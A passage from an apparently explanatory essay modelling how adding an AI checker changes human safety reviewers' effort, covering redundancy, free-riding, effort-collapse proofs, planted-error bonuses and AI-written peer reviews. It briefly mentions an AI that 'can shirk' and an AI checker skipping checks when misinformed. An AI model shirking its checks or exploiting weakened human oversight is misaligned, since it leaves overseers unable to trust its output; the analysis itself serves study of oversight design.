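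With r = 0.8 and the same quadratic cost as before, one reviewer catches 80% of defects. Two reviewers each lower their effort to 0.44 and together catch only 69%. Three catch 72%, and the company would need eight to catch more than 80%.

Cheng finds that adding people helps only if the marginal cost of checking falls fast enough as a person relaxes. When a reviewer's chance of missing a defect rises by 1%, her marginal cost must fall by more than 1%. Under this condition, she relaxes only a little, because extra care soon becomes easier as she does. For the quadratic cost, it holds when each reviewer misses more than half of the defects, which is why adding a second reviewer in the example does harm and adding a third does some good.

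The same condition determines whether an AI with a fixed catch rate helps, and for a quadratic cost the threshold is again r = 1/2. So the damage in the example depends heavily on the shape of the cost curve. Three curves can all describe a reviewer who catches 80% alone but give different results when she is given an AI with q = 0.05.

| How the cost of checking rises | Human catch rate with the AI | System detection rate | AI catch rate that ends her effort |
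|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, ke²/2 | 0.760 | 0.772 | 1.00 |
| In proportion to time, each hour halving the remaining defects | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| In proportion to e/(1 − e), rising very steeply near perfection | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.96 |

Under the second cost curve, independent checks are equivalent to Varian's sum-of-efforts case, because an hour by either checker halves what is left. The AI then makes no difference to safety, while under the third curve it helps slightly. The quadratic curve gives the worst result for safety, even though it is the only one of the three under which an imperfect AI never reduces the human reviewer's effort to zero. In a model, effort can fall without safety falling, and vice versa.

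Which curve fits a real job is an empirical question. If a piece of work contains a well-hidden defect, each hour of looking may have the same chance of finding it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses this assumption to model a person who checks an AI's drafts. In one example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with later if it gets through. A person who minimizes the expected total time lets a defect through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI makes many mistakes or few. Better drafts save her time but don't make the finished work more accurate until they are so good that she stops checking.

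If 10% of drafts are defective, the human reviewer checks each one for a little over 12 minutes. If the company adds an AI reviewer that removes 5% of the defects before she sees the drafts, and she knows its catch rate, she saves about 15 seconds per draft and still lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts. She would stop checking only if the AI removed more than 91% of the defects.

The outcome is much worse if she overestimates the AI. If she believes it removes 90% of the defects when it removes only 5%, she checks each draft for only 50 seconds, and about 8% of drafts go out with a defect. In this model, overtrusting a weak AI ends nearly all of her checking, whereas free-riding on it does almost no harm.

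The constant rate of escaped defects also depends on Lijo's assumption that the person commits to a checking time in advance. If she instead stops as soon as she finds a defect, the escape rate rises slightly as drafts improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective to 0.84% when 2% are.

### Deciding whether to review at all

All these reviewers can reduce their effort slightly. But sometimes a reviewer can only choose between opening the file and approving it unread, because understanding the code takes most of an hour-long review and spending half an hour would be useless.

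Suppose a review catches 60% of defects and the reviewer values each catch at 6, so reviewing a defective change is worth 3.6 to her. An AI that catches 5% of defects (q = 0.05) lowers this to 3.42. If the effort of reviewing is 3 on the same scale, she still reviews with the same care, and the combined catch rate rises from 60% to 62%. If the effort is 3.5, she stops reviewing, and the rate falls to 5%.

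So a nearly useless AI can reduce a reviewer's effort from full to none without any mistake on her part, but only if she was already close to indifferent, with a cost between 3.42 and 3.6. If the costs of a large group of reviewers were spread evenly between 0 and 3.6, one in twenty would stop, which would lower the group's average effort by 5% and its detection rate from 60% to about 59%. To a manager looking at the whole group, a few reviewers suddenly stopping would look like a gradual decline.

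In Lijo's experiment, an AI whose instructions specified the costs checked short business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When given the true error rate, it checked either almost everything or almost nothing, and it switched close to the point where the expected benefit of checking exceeded its cost. When Lijo gave it an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none with the true rate. The experiment shows how all-or-nothing checking can arise when the costs are explicit, but not that people, who have habits and consciences, would switch so sharply.

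A weak AI checker can end the effort of a reviewer who is almost indifferent between checking and not checking. That result doesn't show how much a weak AI can reduce the effort of a reviewer who clearly gains from checking. The next section proves a general limit on that reduction.

### Sagan's guards

The best-known warning about adding people for redundancy concerns nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

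One of his reasons is what he calls "social shirking". In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he points out that redundant machine parts are usually unaware of each other, while guards know about the other guards. Engineers' calculations therefore go wrong when managers apply them to people. A human reviewer paired with an AI that has a fixed catch rate is a mixed case, because only the human adjusts their effort.

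Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines Sagan's assumption that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and, if they act independently, together stop 84% of attacks. Five are 15% effective each and together stop 56%. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero and they stop no attacks.

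That collapse follows from subtracting a fixed amount each time. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Total effectiveness rises to about 92% with five guards, then declines slowly without reaching zero. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the total rises to nearly 100% and stays there over the whole range Bunn plotted. He considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think that a handful of guards makes them all useless.

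Both versions assume a rate of shirking, whereas Cheng's model derives it from costs and punishments. In the example with r = 0.8, effort falls steeply at first, from 0.80 to 0.44 to 0.34, then more and more slowly. This is closer to Bunn's curve than to Sagan's.

Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to win, they might stay and fight. The guards' efforts would then be complements. Bunn found no public data on the strength of any of these effects, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that facilities already stage. But he expected such tests to hide shirking, since guards who know a test is under way will pay attention.

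Sagan's other two reasons don't require anyone to work less. One is that an added component can bring a fault that disables the whole system. A third jet engine may keep an aircraft flying if the other two fail, but it could also explode. According to Sagan, Boeing used such an analysis to conclude that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more. Similarly, an added guard may secretly work for the attackers.

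Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a facility that keeps hiring guards until it reaches a desired level of security. The policy backfired because infiltration made security fall again before it reached that level. Shirking wasted some of the new guards' work and made the infiltration problem worse. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests whether they fit together and can't show how common such failures are.

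Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. He gives the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in the booster rocket, and managers at the company that made the booster at first supported a delay. The managers changed their minds after an official reminded them of a second seal behind the first, but the cold had stiffened both. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes it to procedures that had gradually made known risks seem acceptable.

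A company can overcompensate for an AI reviewer even if its human reviewers work as hard as before. Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of defects alone and 81% with the AI. If the company feels safe enough to release twice as many changes, and the same proportion of them are defective, then 38 defects will reach the public for every 20 that did before.

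## The proof that a nearly useless AI can end effort

In the previous section, a weak second check ended a reviewer's effort only if she was almost indifferent between checking and not checking. Taitler and Ben-Porat proved that however little an AI contributes, there is a team in which adding it makes one member go from full effort to none. This result sounds much stronger, but its short proof relies on a team member who is exactly indifferent.

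### A shared project with free AI

In their model, a manager picks a team for a joint project, and AI does the jobs of anyone the manager leaves out. Each member i chooses an effort eᵢ between 0 and 1, which has a private cost, and decides whether to use AI, which is free. Effort and AI together determine the member's contribution sᵢ, and neither lowers it. The contributions produce a shared benefit F. Each member receives a fixed share of F, and the manager keeps the rest.

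F is a sum of products of contributions, such as 8s₁s₂, with no negative terms. Multiplying the contributions makes them complements. Taitler and Ben-Porat give the example of software, which may fail completely if either the part users see or the part that runs behind it is missing.

Such a team can have several equilibria. If F = 8s₁s₂ and there is no AI, neither person gains by working alone, so both doing nothing is an equilibrium. But with complements, there is always one equilibrium in which every member works at least as hard, and is at least as well off, as in any other. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume the team plays this equilibrium, with and without AI.

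### An AI that does most of one person's work

The first example has two players. Suppose player 1 is an engineer who writes a change to the safety filter, and player 2 is a reviewer who writes an assessment of it. Each receives 30% of F = 8s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are their contributions. With effort e₁, the engineer contributes √e₁ at a cost of ln(1 + e₁), and the AI doesn't help him. With effort e₂, the reviewer contributes √e₂ by herself or √(e₂ + 0.2) with the AI, at a cost of 3 ln(1 + e₂) either way.

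Without AI, the engineer makes full effort. The reviewer's payoff is then 2.4√e₂ − 3 ln(1 + e₂), which is highest at e₂ = 0.25, so the shared benefit is 8 × 1 × 0.5 = 4. With AI, the reviewer's payoff becomes 2.4√(e₂ + 0.2) − 3 ln(1 + e₂). Her first bit of effort now adds about 2.68 per unit to her payoff and subtracts 3. More effort wouldn't leave her better off either, so she makes none. The engineer still makes full effort, and the shared benefit falls to 8 × √0.2, or about 3.58.

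| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's effort | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shared benefit | 4 | 3.58 |
| Engineer's payoff | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Reviewer's payoff | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Manager's payoff | 1.60 | 1.43 |

The reviewer gains more than the other two lose, because she saves 0.67 in effort while the shared benefit falls by only 0.42.

The AI in this example is not weak, since it replaces 0.2 units of effort, four-fifths of what the reviewer had been supplying, and by itself produces 89% of her former contribution. If it replaced only 0.01 units, her effort would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23 and the shared benefit from 4 to about 3.95. Taitler and Ben-Porat needed a different game to get a collapse from a nearly useless AI.

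### The proof step by step

In the new game, the engineer contributes e₁. The reviewer contributes √e₂ without AI and √(e₂ + ε) with it, where ε is the small amount of effort that the AI replaces. Each receives a quarter of F = 4s₁s₂, which is s₁s₂. The engineer's payoff is this full share, and the reviewer's is the share minus √e₂ for her effort.

Without AI, the engineer makes full effort because nothing is subtracted from his payoff for it. The reviewer then receives √e₂, minus √e₂ for her effort, so her payoff is zero whatever she does. Every effort level from none to full is therefore a best choice for her, and each gives an equilibrium. The engineer's payoff is √e₂, so he does best when she makes full effort. No equilibrium is better for either of them than full effort from both, which Taitler and Ben-Porat take as the outcome without AI.

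Once the AI is added, the engineer still makes full effort, and the reviewer earns √(e₂ + ε) − √e₂, which decreases as her effort rises. With ε = 0.01, she earns 0.1 by doing nothing, about 0.01 at an effort of 0.25, and 0.005 at full effort. In the only equilibrium, she now does nothing. The shared benefit drops from 4 to 0.4, or to 0.04 if ε is 0.0001. The weaker AI does more damage because her effort still falls to zero and the AI makes up for less of it.

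Without the AI, the reviewer is indifferent between effort levels. The AI makes her prefer zero effort because it adds more to her contribution when she does nothing (0.1) than when she works at full effort (0.005). If it added the same amount at every effort level, she would stay indifferent, and she would still work at full effort in the best equilibrium.

The published proof contains two slips, both easy to fix. The theorem (Proposition 3.6) requires the AI to add no more than ε to a contribution, but the AI in the proof adds √ε at zero effort, which is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. Replacing ε with ε² under the square root fixes this, and the rest of the proof still works.

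The other slip is in Proposition 3.7, which is about the ratio of the shared benefit without AI to the shared benefit with it. As printed, the claim is that this ratio can be less than 1/√ε, which would be true even of an AI that changed nothing. The ratio in the proof is exactly 1/√ε, so the intended claim must be that the ratio can be at least that large. With ε² under the root, the ratio is 1/ε, which is even larger when ε is below 1.

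### How close to indifferent the reviewer must be

In contract theory, economists usually assume that a worker who is indifferent between actions takes the one the employer prefers. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) defend this assumption in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* by arguing that a tiny change would make the worker strictly prefer that action. In the proof, adding the AI is a tiny change that makes an indifferent reviewer strictly prefer to make no effort.

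*Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) also considers the opposite convention, in which an indifferent worker does what is worst for the employer. Under that convention, the reviewer would have made no effort even before the AI arrived, so the AI would have changed nothing. The size of the collapse in the proof therefore depends on how the reviewer is assumed to act when she is indifferent.

An exact tie isn't essential, however. Suppose full effort is worth 1 + δ to the reviewer and still costs her 1, perhaps because the manager raises her share. Without AI she earns δ√e₂, so she strictly prefers full effort. With the AI she earns (1 + δ)√(e₂ + ε) − √e₂. The table gives her payoffs when ε = 0.01.

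| Worth of full effort (1 + δ) | Payoff at full effort | Payoff at no effort | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.100 | None |
| 1.05 | 0.055 | 0.105 | None |
| 1.10 | 0.105 | 0.110 | None |
| 1.11 | 0.116 | 0.111 | Full |
| 1.20 | 0.206 | 0.120 | Full |

She stops only if δ is less than √(1 + ε) + √ε − 1. This threshold is about 0.105 when ε = 0.01 and about 0.010 when ε = 0.0001. If a large group of reviewers had values of δ spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in ten would stop working when ε = 0.01, and about one in a hundred when ε = 0.0001.

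Concern for a colleague has the same effect as a larger share. If the reviewer values each unit of the engineer's payoff at δ units of her own, the formula doesn't change. With ε = 0.01, she keeps working if she gives his payoff a little over a tenth of the weight she gives hers. A reviewer who makes full effort when indifferent, because it helps her colleague, presumably cares about his payoff to some degree, and she would still care after the AI arrived.

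She never chooses a moderate effort in this game because the cost of effort, √e₂, is unusual. The first hundredth of full effort has a cost of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of full effort. Her contribution without AI is also √e₂, so each unit of contribution has the same cost and she has no reason to stop partway. Under the cost ke²/2 from the earlier sections, a weak AI lowers effort only slightly.

### A limit on what a weak AI can do

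The dependence on near-indifference isn't peculiar to this game. Suppose an AI never lowers a person's payoff and raises it by at most η at any level of effort, while everyone else behaves as before. Write U(e) for the payoff without the AI and A(e) for what the AI adds, so that A(e) lies between 0 and η. With the AI, the advantage of full effort over none is

[U(1) + A(1)] − [U(0) + A(0)] ≥ U(1) − U(0) − η.

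The AI can end effort only if full effort previously beat no effort by at most η, because otherwise the right-hand side is positive and the person won't stop. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the cost or how contributions combine, and it works for any other effort level in place of full effort.

The reviewer in the first section, with a stake of 6 and a steepness of 10, gains 1.8 by catching 60% of defects instead of none. An AI that catches one defect in ten is worth at most 0.6 to her, so it can't end her effort. The limit rules this out for any AI that catches less than 30% of defects. More generally, if the cost is ke²/2, an AI can't end a reviewer's effort unless it catches at least half the share of defects that she catches alone.

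Partial reductions in effort are limited too. With the AI, the reviewer won't choose an effort level that, without it, would have left her more than η worse off than her best choice. When η is 0.6, this keeps her catch rate above about 25%. Her catch rate actually falls much less, from 60% to 54%, because the limit allows for the most damaging pattern of help an AI could give.

The theorem and the limit are compatible because they fix different things first. Taitler and Ben-Porat fix the AI's strength and then choose a team to suit it. The weaker the AI, the closer to indifference the chosen worker must be. If we instead start with a particular worker who strictly gains from full effort, and her colleagues don't change their behaviour, she will keep working alongside any sufficiently weak AI.

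A reviewer who overtrusts the AI may stop checking despite this limit, because her decision depends on how much she believes the AI is worth. If she thinks it catches 90% of defects, she values it at up to 5.4, three times what she gains by checking. The company can also bring her closer to indifference, for example by giving her less credit for catches once it has installed the AI.

### Why a worker might be nearly indifferent

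An employer who pays as little as possible for effort can make workers nearly indifferent between careful and less careful work, so more of them are at risk than if near-indifference arose only by chance. In one of Dütting and colleagues' examples, the employer's best contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise. Careful work costs the worker 2 and produces that outcome five times in six, while less careful work costs 1 and produces it half the time. The worker expects to gain 0.5 either way, but the employer keeps 3.5 on average if the work is careful and only 2.5 if it isn't.

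In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) study how AI affects a worker in this position. They assume it makes adequate work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. Suppose a good result is worth 6.5 to a firm. High effort always produces one and costs the worker 3, while low effort produces one half the time and costs 1. The worker has no other source of income, and pay can't be negative. The cheapest way to get high effort is to pay 4 for a good result and nothing for a bad one, which leaves the worker with 1 on average at either level of effort.

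Now an AI lowers the cost of low effort from 1 to 0.9. At the old pay, the worker would switch to low effort. The firm would keep 2.3 on average if it raised the payment to 4.2 to restore high effort, and 2.35 if it accepted low effort and paid a flat 0.9, so it accepts low effort. Before the AI, high effort earned the firm 2.5 and low effort would have earned it 2.25. Cutting the cost of low effort by 0.1 has therefore halved the chance of a good result, lowered the firm's profit and reduced the worker's gain from 1 to nothing. The firm might prefer to ban the AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that employers often can't tell when their staff use a chatbot.

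These models assume that the employer knows the minimum pay each worker needs to make an effort. A firm that has to guess will pay some people more than that, and a weak AI won't be enough to make those people stop trying. The models fit safety reviewers even less well, since much of reviewers' motivation comes from conscience and reputation, which no employer has cut to the minimum. Some reviewers will still be close to indifferent between making an effort and not, but there is no reason to expect most of them to be.

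A small extra payment may also be enough to sway someone who is nearly indifferent between making an effort and not. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) considers workers who may settle for any action whose payoff is within a small margin of the best. In one of its examples, the employer can secure effort with an extra payment equal to that margin.

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's game with ε = 0.01, the manager could restore the reviewer's full effort by raising her share from 25% to 27.7%, and would then receive about 1.90 instead of 0.20. Taitler and Ben-Porat hold the shares fixed and leave adjusting them to future work. But *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as AI improves.

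### How one person's collapse can spread

The limit holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. When efforts are complements, one nearly indifferent person who stops working can cause colleagues to stop too, even if they had good reasons to work.

The game in the proof can show this with one change. Suppose the engineer's effort now reduces his payoff by 0.5e₁. Without AI, both make full effort, and he gains 0.5 by working, so he is far from indifferent. An AI with ε = 0.01 doesn't help him with his own work, but it makes the reviewer stop, and her contribution drops from 1 to 0.1. Full effort would now add 0.1 to his payoff and subtract 0.5, so he stops too. The shared benefit falls from 4 to zero, whereas in the original game it fell only to 0.4.

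Roberts and Milgrom (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that if players in such games adjust their choices by trial and error, under a broad class of learning rules, they end up between the lowest and highest equilibria. The changed game with AI has only one equilibrium, so the engineer and the reviewer would eventually stop working even if neither had analysed the game.

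A collapse in effort can also spread down a line of workers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim show that the cheapest pay scheme leaves every worker indifferent between making an effort and not, as long as the previous worker made one. Suppose a project has three workers and succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 if none, one, two or three of them make an effort. Effort costs each worker 1, and the cheapest payments for success are about 1.43, 1.67 and 2.50 for the first, second and third worker.

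If an AI makes idleness slightly more attractive to the first worker, he stops working. The second worker sees this and stops too, because working would raise the chance of success only to 40%. That would bring him 0.67, less than the 1 he gives up by making the effort. The third has even less reason to work, so he also stops, and the chance of success falls from 80% to 10%. The same paper shows that an AI can end such a cascade if it reliably does a whole task, because the next worker sees finished work and keeps working.

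A manager can start a collapse by replacing the wrong person. In another of Taitler and Ben-Porat's examples, an excellent AI could do 0.99 units of a reviewer's job, and she adds 0.02. The engineer is nearly indifferent to working, because his effort costs him 1 and brings him 1.01 while she is there. If the manager replaces her with the AI, his effort brings him only 0.99, so he stops and the project produces nothing. Taitler (2026), in *Economics of Content Creation With Generative AI*, concludes that any employee who contributes more than the AI can be critical to the team.

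A manager may not foresee that replacing one worker with AI can lead another to stop working. In another example, a manager who receives about 0.56 could expect 1.34 after replacing one of two workers with AI, if the other kept working as before. But the other worker would stop, and the manager would get nothing. Even a manager who foresees such reactions may struggle to choose well, because Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that finding the best team is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. They give an efficient method for projects in which contributions are added together.

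They also simulated 10,000 random projects with twelve possible workers. The best team had at least ten people in about 70% of cases, and most of the remaining projects did best with no people. They then let the manager remove anyone whose removal looked profitable at current effort levels, let the remaining workers adjust their effort, and repeated this until nothing changed. About 80% of the projects ended with no human workers.

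We can infer little about weak AI from that figure. The simulation multiplied all twelve contributions together, so one poor contribution spoiled everyone's work. It also drew the AI's productivity from the same range as the workers', which made the AI as productive, on average, as a person at full effort.

### Which reviewers the model fits

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, the AI's work becomes part of its user's contribution, as it does when an AI drafts a reviewer's report. If the reviewer signs the draft unread, it counts as her contribution, and her own reading would add less to it than to a blank page.

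The model fits a separate AI reviewer less well. Independent checks are substitutes, so the formula for their system detection rate, e + q − eq, includes a negative term. Taitler and Ben-Porat exclude negative terms between team members and leave "substitutable relationships" for future work. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a blind double check in which the AI counts as a second team member, but the limit does, because it doesn't assume any particular way of combining contributions.

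If the engineer's tests and the reviewer's reading could each catch the fault in the safety filter, substitution also gives the engineer more reason to test once he learns that she has stopped reading.

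## Models in which effort collapses past a threshold of AI quality

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's proof, a nearly indifferent worker stops making an effort when given a nearly useless AI. In several other models, effort collapses when the AI is good at its job, because people gain little by checking work that is almost always right. They usually keep working hard when the AI is weak. An important exception is an AI that finds few faults but writes convincing reports.

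### Paying people to correct a reliable AI

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which it costs more to keep people checking an AI as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li extend this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI does a task and gets it wrong with probability p. A person checks the result and, if it is wrong, corrects it with probability e. Her employer can't see her effort, but pays her R whenever the final result is correct.

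Suppose an AI judges whether each change to the safety filter is safe, and a reviewer corrects its verdicts. A verdict is still wrong after her check only if the AI erred and she missed the error, which happens with probability p(1 − e). If effort costs her e²/2, her payoff is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

When she raises e slightly, she gains Rp and loses e per unit of added effort, so she chooses e = Rp, or full effort if Rp is above 1. She makes this effort on every verdict because she can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. The earlier examples covered only defective changes, so they left out how rare defects are.

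| AI error rate p | Reward R | Reviewer's effort e | Verdicts still wrong | Average pay per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 4.0% | 3.84 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.50 | 6.25% | 3.75 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 4.0% | 3.84 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.84% | 3.93 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.4% | 39.84 |

With a reward of 4, the reviewer's effort is 0.8 when the AI errs in 20% of cases and 0.08 when it errs in 2%. To restore an effort of 0.8 at the lower error rate, the company has to raise the reward to 40. It would pay about 2,500 more for each additional wrong verdict she prevented, although the effort costs her only 0.32 per verdict. Most of the money would pay her for verdicts the AI got right without her.

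A weak AI leaves effort high here, and the reviewer makes full effort if the AI errs in at least a quarter of cases. The final results are worst when the AI is of intermediate quality. Cutting its error rate from 20% to 12.5% raises the share of wrong verdicts from 4% to 6.25%, and the company is no better off until the AI errs in less than 5% of cases. Going from 20% to 5% removes 75% of the AI's errors, which was also the break-even point for two independent checks when the reviewer caught 80% of defects alone.

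A company might therefore prefer a worse AI. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, rational leaders may delay adopting advanced AI, use it without checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In one extension of its model, the employer would choose an AI that can shirk over one that always does its part.

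Bastani and Cachon also found that checking costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI errs in 2% of verdicts overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the changes, such as those that affect long conversations. It errs on 20% of those changes, so a reward of 4 is enough to get an effort of 0.8. The reviewer can ignore the other changes, and only 0.4% of all verdicts remain wrong. When the errors could be anywhere, the company had to offer a reward of 40 to get the same result.

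### Two impossibility theorems

Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about pay that depends only on whether results are correct. One covers risk-neutral workers whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct results. To keep their effort above any fixed level, average pay must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort level. The minimum pay therefore grows tenfold when the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value.

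The other theorem covers any rule under which more correct results never reduce pay, such as bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. For workers who don't mind risk, average pay must be at least C log(1/p). This minimum also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, log(1/p) rises only from about 1.6 to 3.9.

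Both proofs start from the observation that a little more effort improves the accuracy of the final results in proportion to p. To make that effort worthwhile, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least C/p. Under a straight-line rule, this rate is the same at every level of accuracy, so the total pay is large too. Under a curved rule, pay can stay low for mediocre accuracy and rise steeply only near perfection, which makes the rule cheaper.

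The proof of the more general theorem assumes that one pay rule has to work at every value of p. An employer who knows p can spend much less by paying only for flawless batches. Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases, and the employer pays the reviewer 48.7 for each flawless batch of 50 verdicts and nothing for the rest. Her best effort is again 0.8. About 82% of her batches are flawless, and her pay averages 0.80 per verdict instead of 39.84.

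This scheme has three drawbacks. The reviewer loses the pay for 50 verdicts if she misses a single error, which would deter people who dislike risk. The batches also have to grow as the AI improves, to about 1,000 verdicts when it errs in one case in a thousand. And the company must find out whether every verdict in the batch was right, which it often can't do in safety work.

### Bonuses for catching planted errors

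Yin and colleagues propose a remedy in which the company, with probability ρ, replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong and pays the reviewer a bonus b if she corrects it. They call these sentinel tasks, which are a kind of planted defect. With the same cost of effort, the reviewer gains ρb from each unit of effort and chooses e = ρb.

If 5% of the verdicts are planted errors and the bonus is 16, the reviewer's effort is 0.8. Her effort would be the same whether the AI erred in 20% of ordinary cases or one in a million, because her reward depends on how often the company plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. The company pays an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per verdict in bonuses, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors.

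Part of the saving comes from paying the reviewer for catching errors rather than for correct results. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, a bonus of 40 for each genuine error she corrects would produce the same effort at the same average cost. But the company would have to confirm each correction, and raise the bonus to 400 if the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%. With planted errors, the company knows the right answers in advance and can keep the bonus the same as the AI improves.

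The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise planted errors before checking. Their effort on an ordinary verdict depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. If our reviewer puts that chance at 4% instead of 5%, her effort falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If she can always tell which verdicts are planted, she checks those and ignores the rest.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors hard to spot. A company can reuse real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. These look exactly like the AI's other mistakes, but they are in limited supply and become useless once reviewers remember them. The company can also alter the AI's current output, which is easier to do in bulk but may produce unfamiliar kinds of errors. The unfamiliarity matters less in tasks like proofreading, where most of the work is finding the error, because a reviewer still has to read carefully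 to find even an odd-looking one.

Numerical answers are harder to alter because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a figure that is slightly wrong, while even a careless one will notice a figure that is far off.

In tests with simulated workers, using data from an opinion survey and data on proteins, the scheme reduced the budget needed for equally precise estimates by roughly 70% to 80%. The simulated workers followed the model's effort formula, or a weaker version of it in a robustness check, so the tests don't show whether real people would respond to the bonus.

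A related bonus has worked with real people. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. If a correct answer is worth 10 units more to her than a wrong one, and the effort of working one out lowers her payoff by 1 unit, she accepts the AI's answer whenever its accuracy is no more than 10 percentage points below hers. So she may knowingly rely on an AI that is right 72% of the time when she would be right 80% of the time.

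In their experiment, 180 people classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for working it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for working it out themselves on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the joint results of people and AI. The flat bonus encouraged people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy. The experiment supports rewarding effort where the AI is likely to fail, but it didn't use planted errors.

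### When the AI only has to look convincing

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic peer review, in which researchers assess papers for a journal, usually for little or no pay. A researcher invited to review can decline, read the paper and write a real review, or submit a report written by AI. The editor rewards reports that look diligent, for example by thinking better of the reviewer.

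Suppose accepting an invitation has a baseline payoff of −0.4, because of deadlines and administration, and a report that looks fully diligent brings an appearance reward of 1. A real review also costs the reviewer c, which is lower for more conscientious people. An AI-written report costs no effort but earns only a fraction γ of the appearance reward, where γ measures how plausible it looks. Her payoffs are then:

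- 0 if she declines
- 0.6 − c if she writes a real review
- γ − 0.4 if she submits an AI-written report.

Submitting an AI report becomes at least as good as declining when γ reaches 0.4. In general, this threshold is the cost of accepting divided by the appearance reward. Suppose c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across researchers. Below the threshold, 60% of them accept and write real reviews. At the threshold, the other 40% also accept, but submit AI reports, so the share of submitted reports that are real reviews falls abruptly from 100% to 60%.

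At this point, everyone who wrote real reviews before still does, and the average falls only because shirkers have joined. If the AI becomes more convincing, these reviewers stop one by one, each when γ passes 1 − c. A reviewer with c = 0.2, for example, goes from full effort to none when γ passes 0.8. Only 30% write real reviews when γ is 0.7, and nobody does when it reaches 1.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI can find faults. An AI that never found one could still write a report with a γ of 0.9, and five in six of the researchers who would otherwise have written real reviews would then stop making the effort. A weak AI reviewer can therefore end effort in a second way, even when reviewers aren't nearly indifferent to begin with. Without AI, for example, the reviewer with c = 0.2 gains 0.4 from a real review and would lose 0.4 by submitting a worthless report.

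The limit in the previous section still holds because it concerns the AI's value to the reviewer. Here the AI adds 0.9 to her payoff from shirking, although it catches nothing for the journal. A company that judged an AI reviewer only by its catch rate would overlook this effect on the reviewer's incentives.

The sudden drop at 0.4 depends on reviewers being free to decline, which safety reviewers often aren't. If everyone must submit a report, a reviewer does real work as long as c is below 1 − γ. If c is uniformly distributed across reviewers, the share of real reviews then declines steadily as γ rises. The share would still drop suddenly if most reviewers had similar values of c.

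The model also gives reviewers no stake in finding faults, since conscientiousness only lowers their cost of effort. If doing a real review were worth an extra 0.3 to the reviewer with c = 0.2, she would prefer it to even a perfect imitation. The model therefore fits a reviewer who cares mainly about having a good report on file. (Evidence from real peer review comes in a later section.)

Detecting AI-written reports lets the editor discard them and can also deter reviewers from submitting them. If 60% of reports are real and the editor detects and discards half of the others, 75% of the remaining reports are real. Hakobyan focuses on this first effect by assuming that reviewers ignore detection when they decide what to do. If reviewers expected a 50% chance of losing the appearance reward, everyone with c below 0.5 would keep working, however convincing the AI became.

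### When the AI usually does the job

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) adds a worker's effort, her skill and the AI's help into a total. In the basic model, the AI always works and each unit of effort is equally burdensome. The worker makes just enough effort to bring the total to the level beyond which more isn't worthwhile for her.

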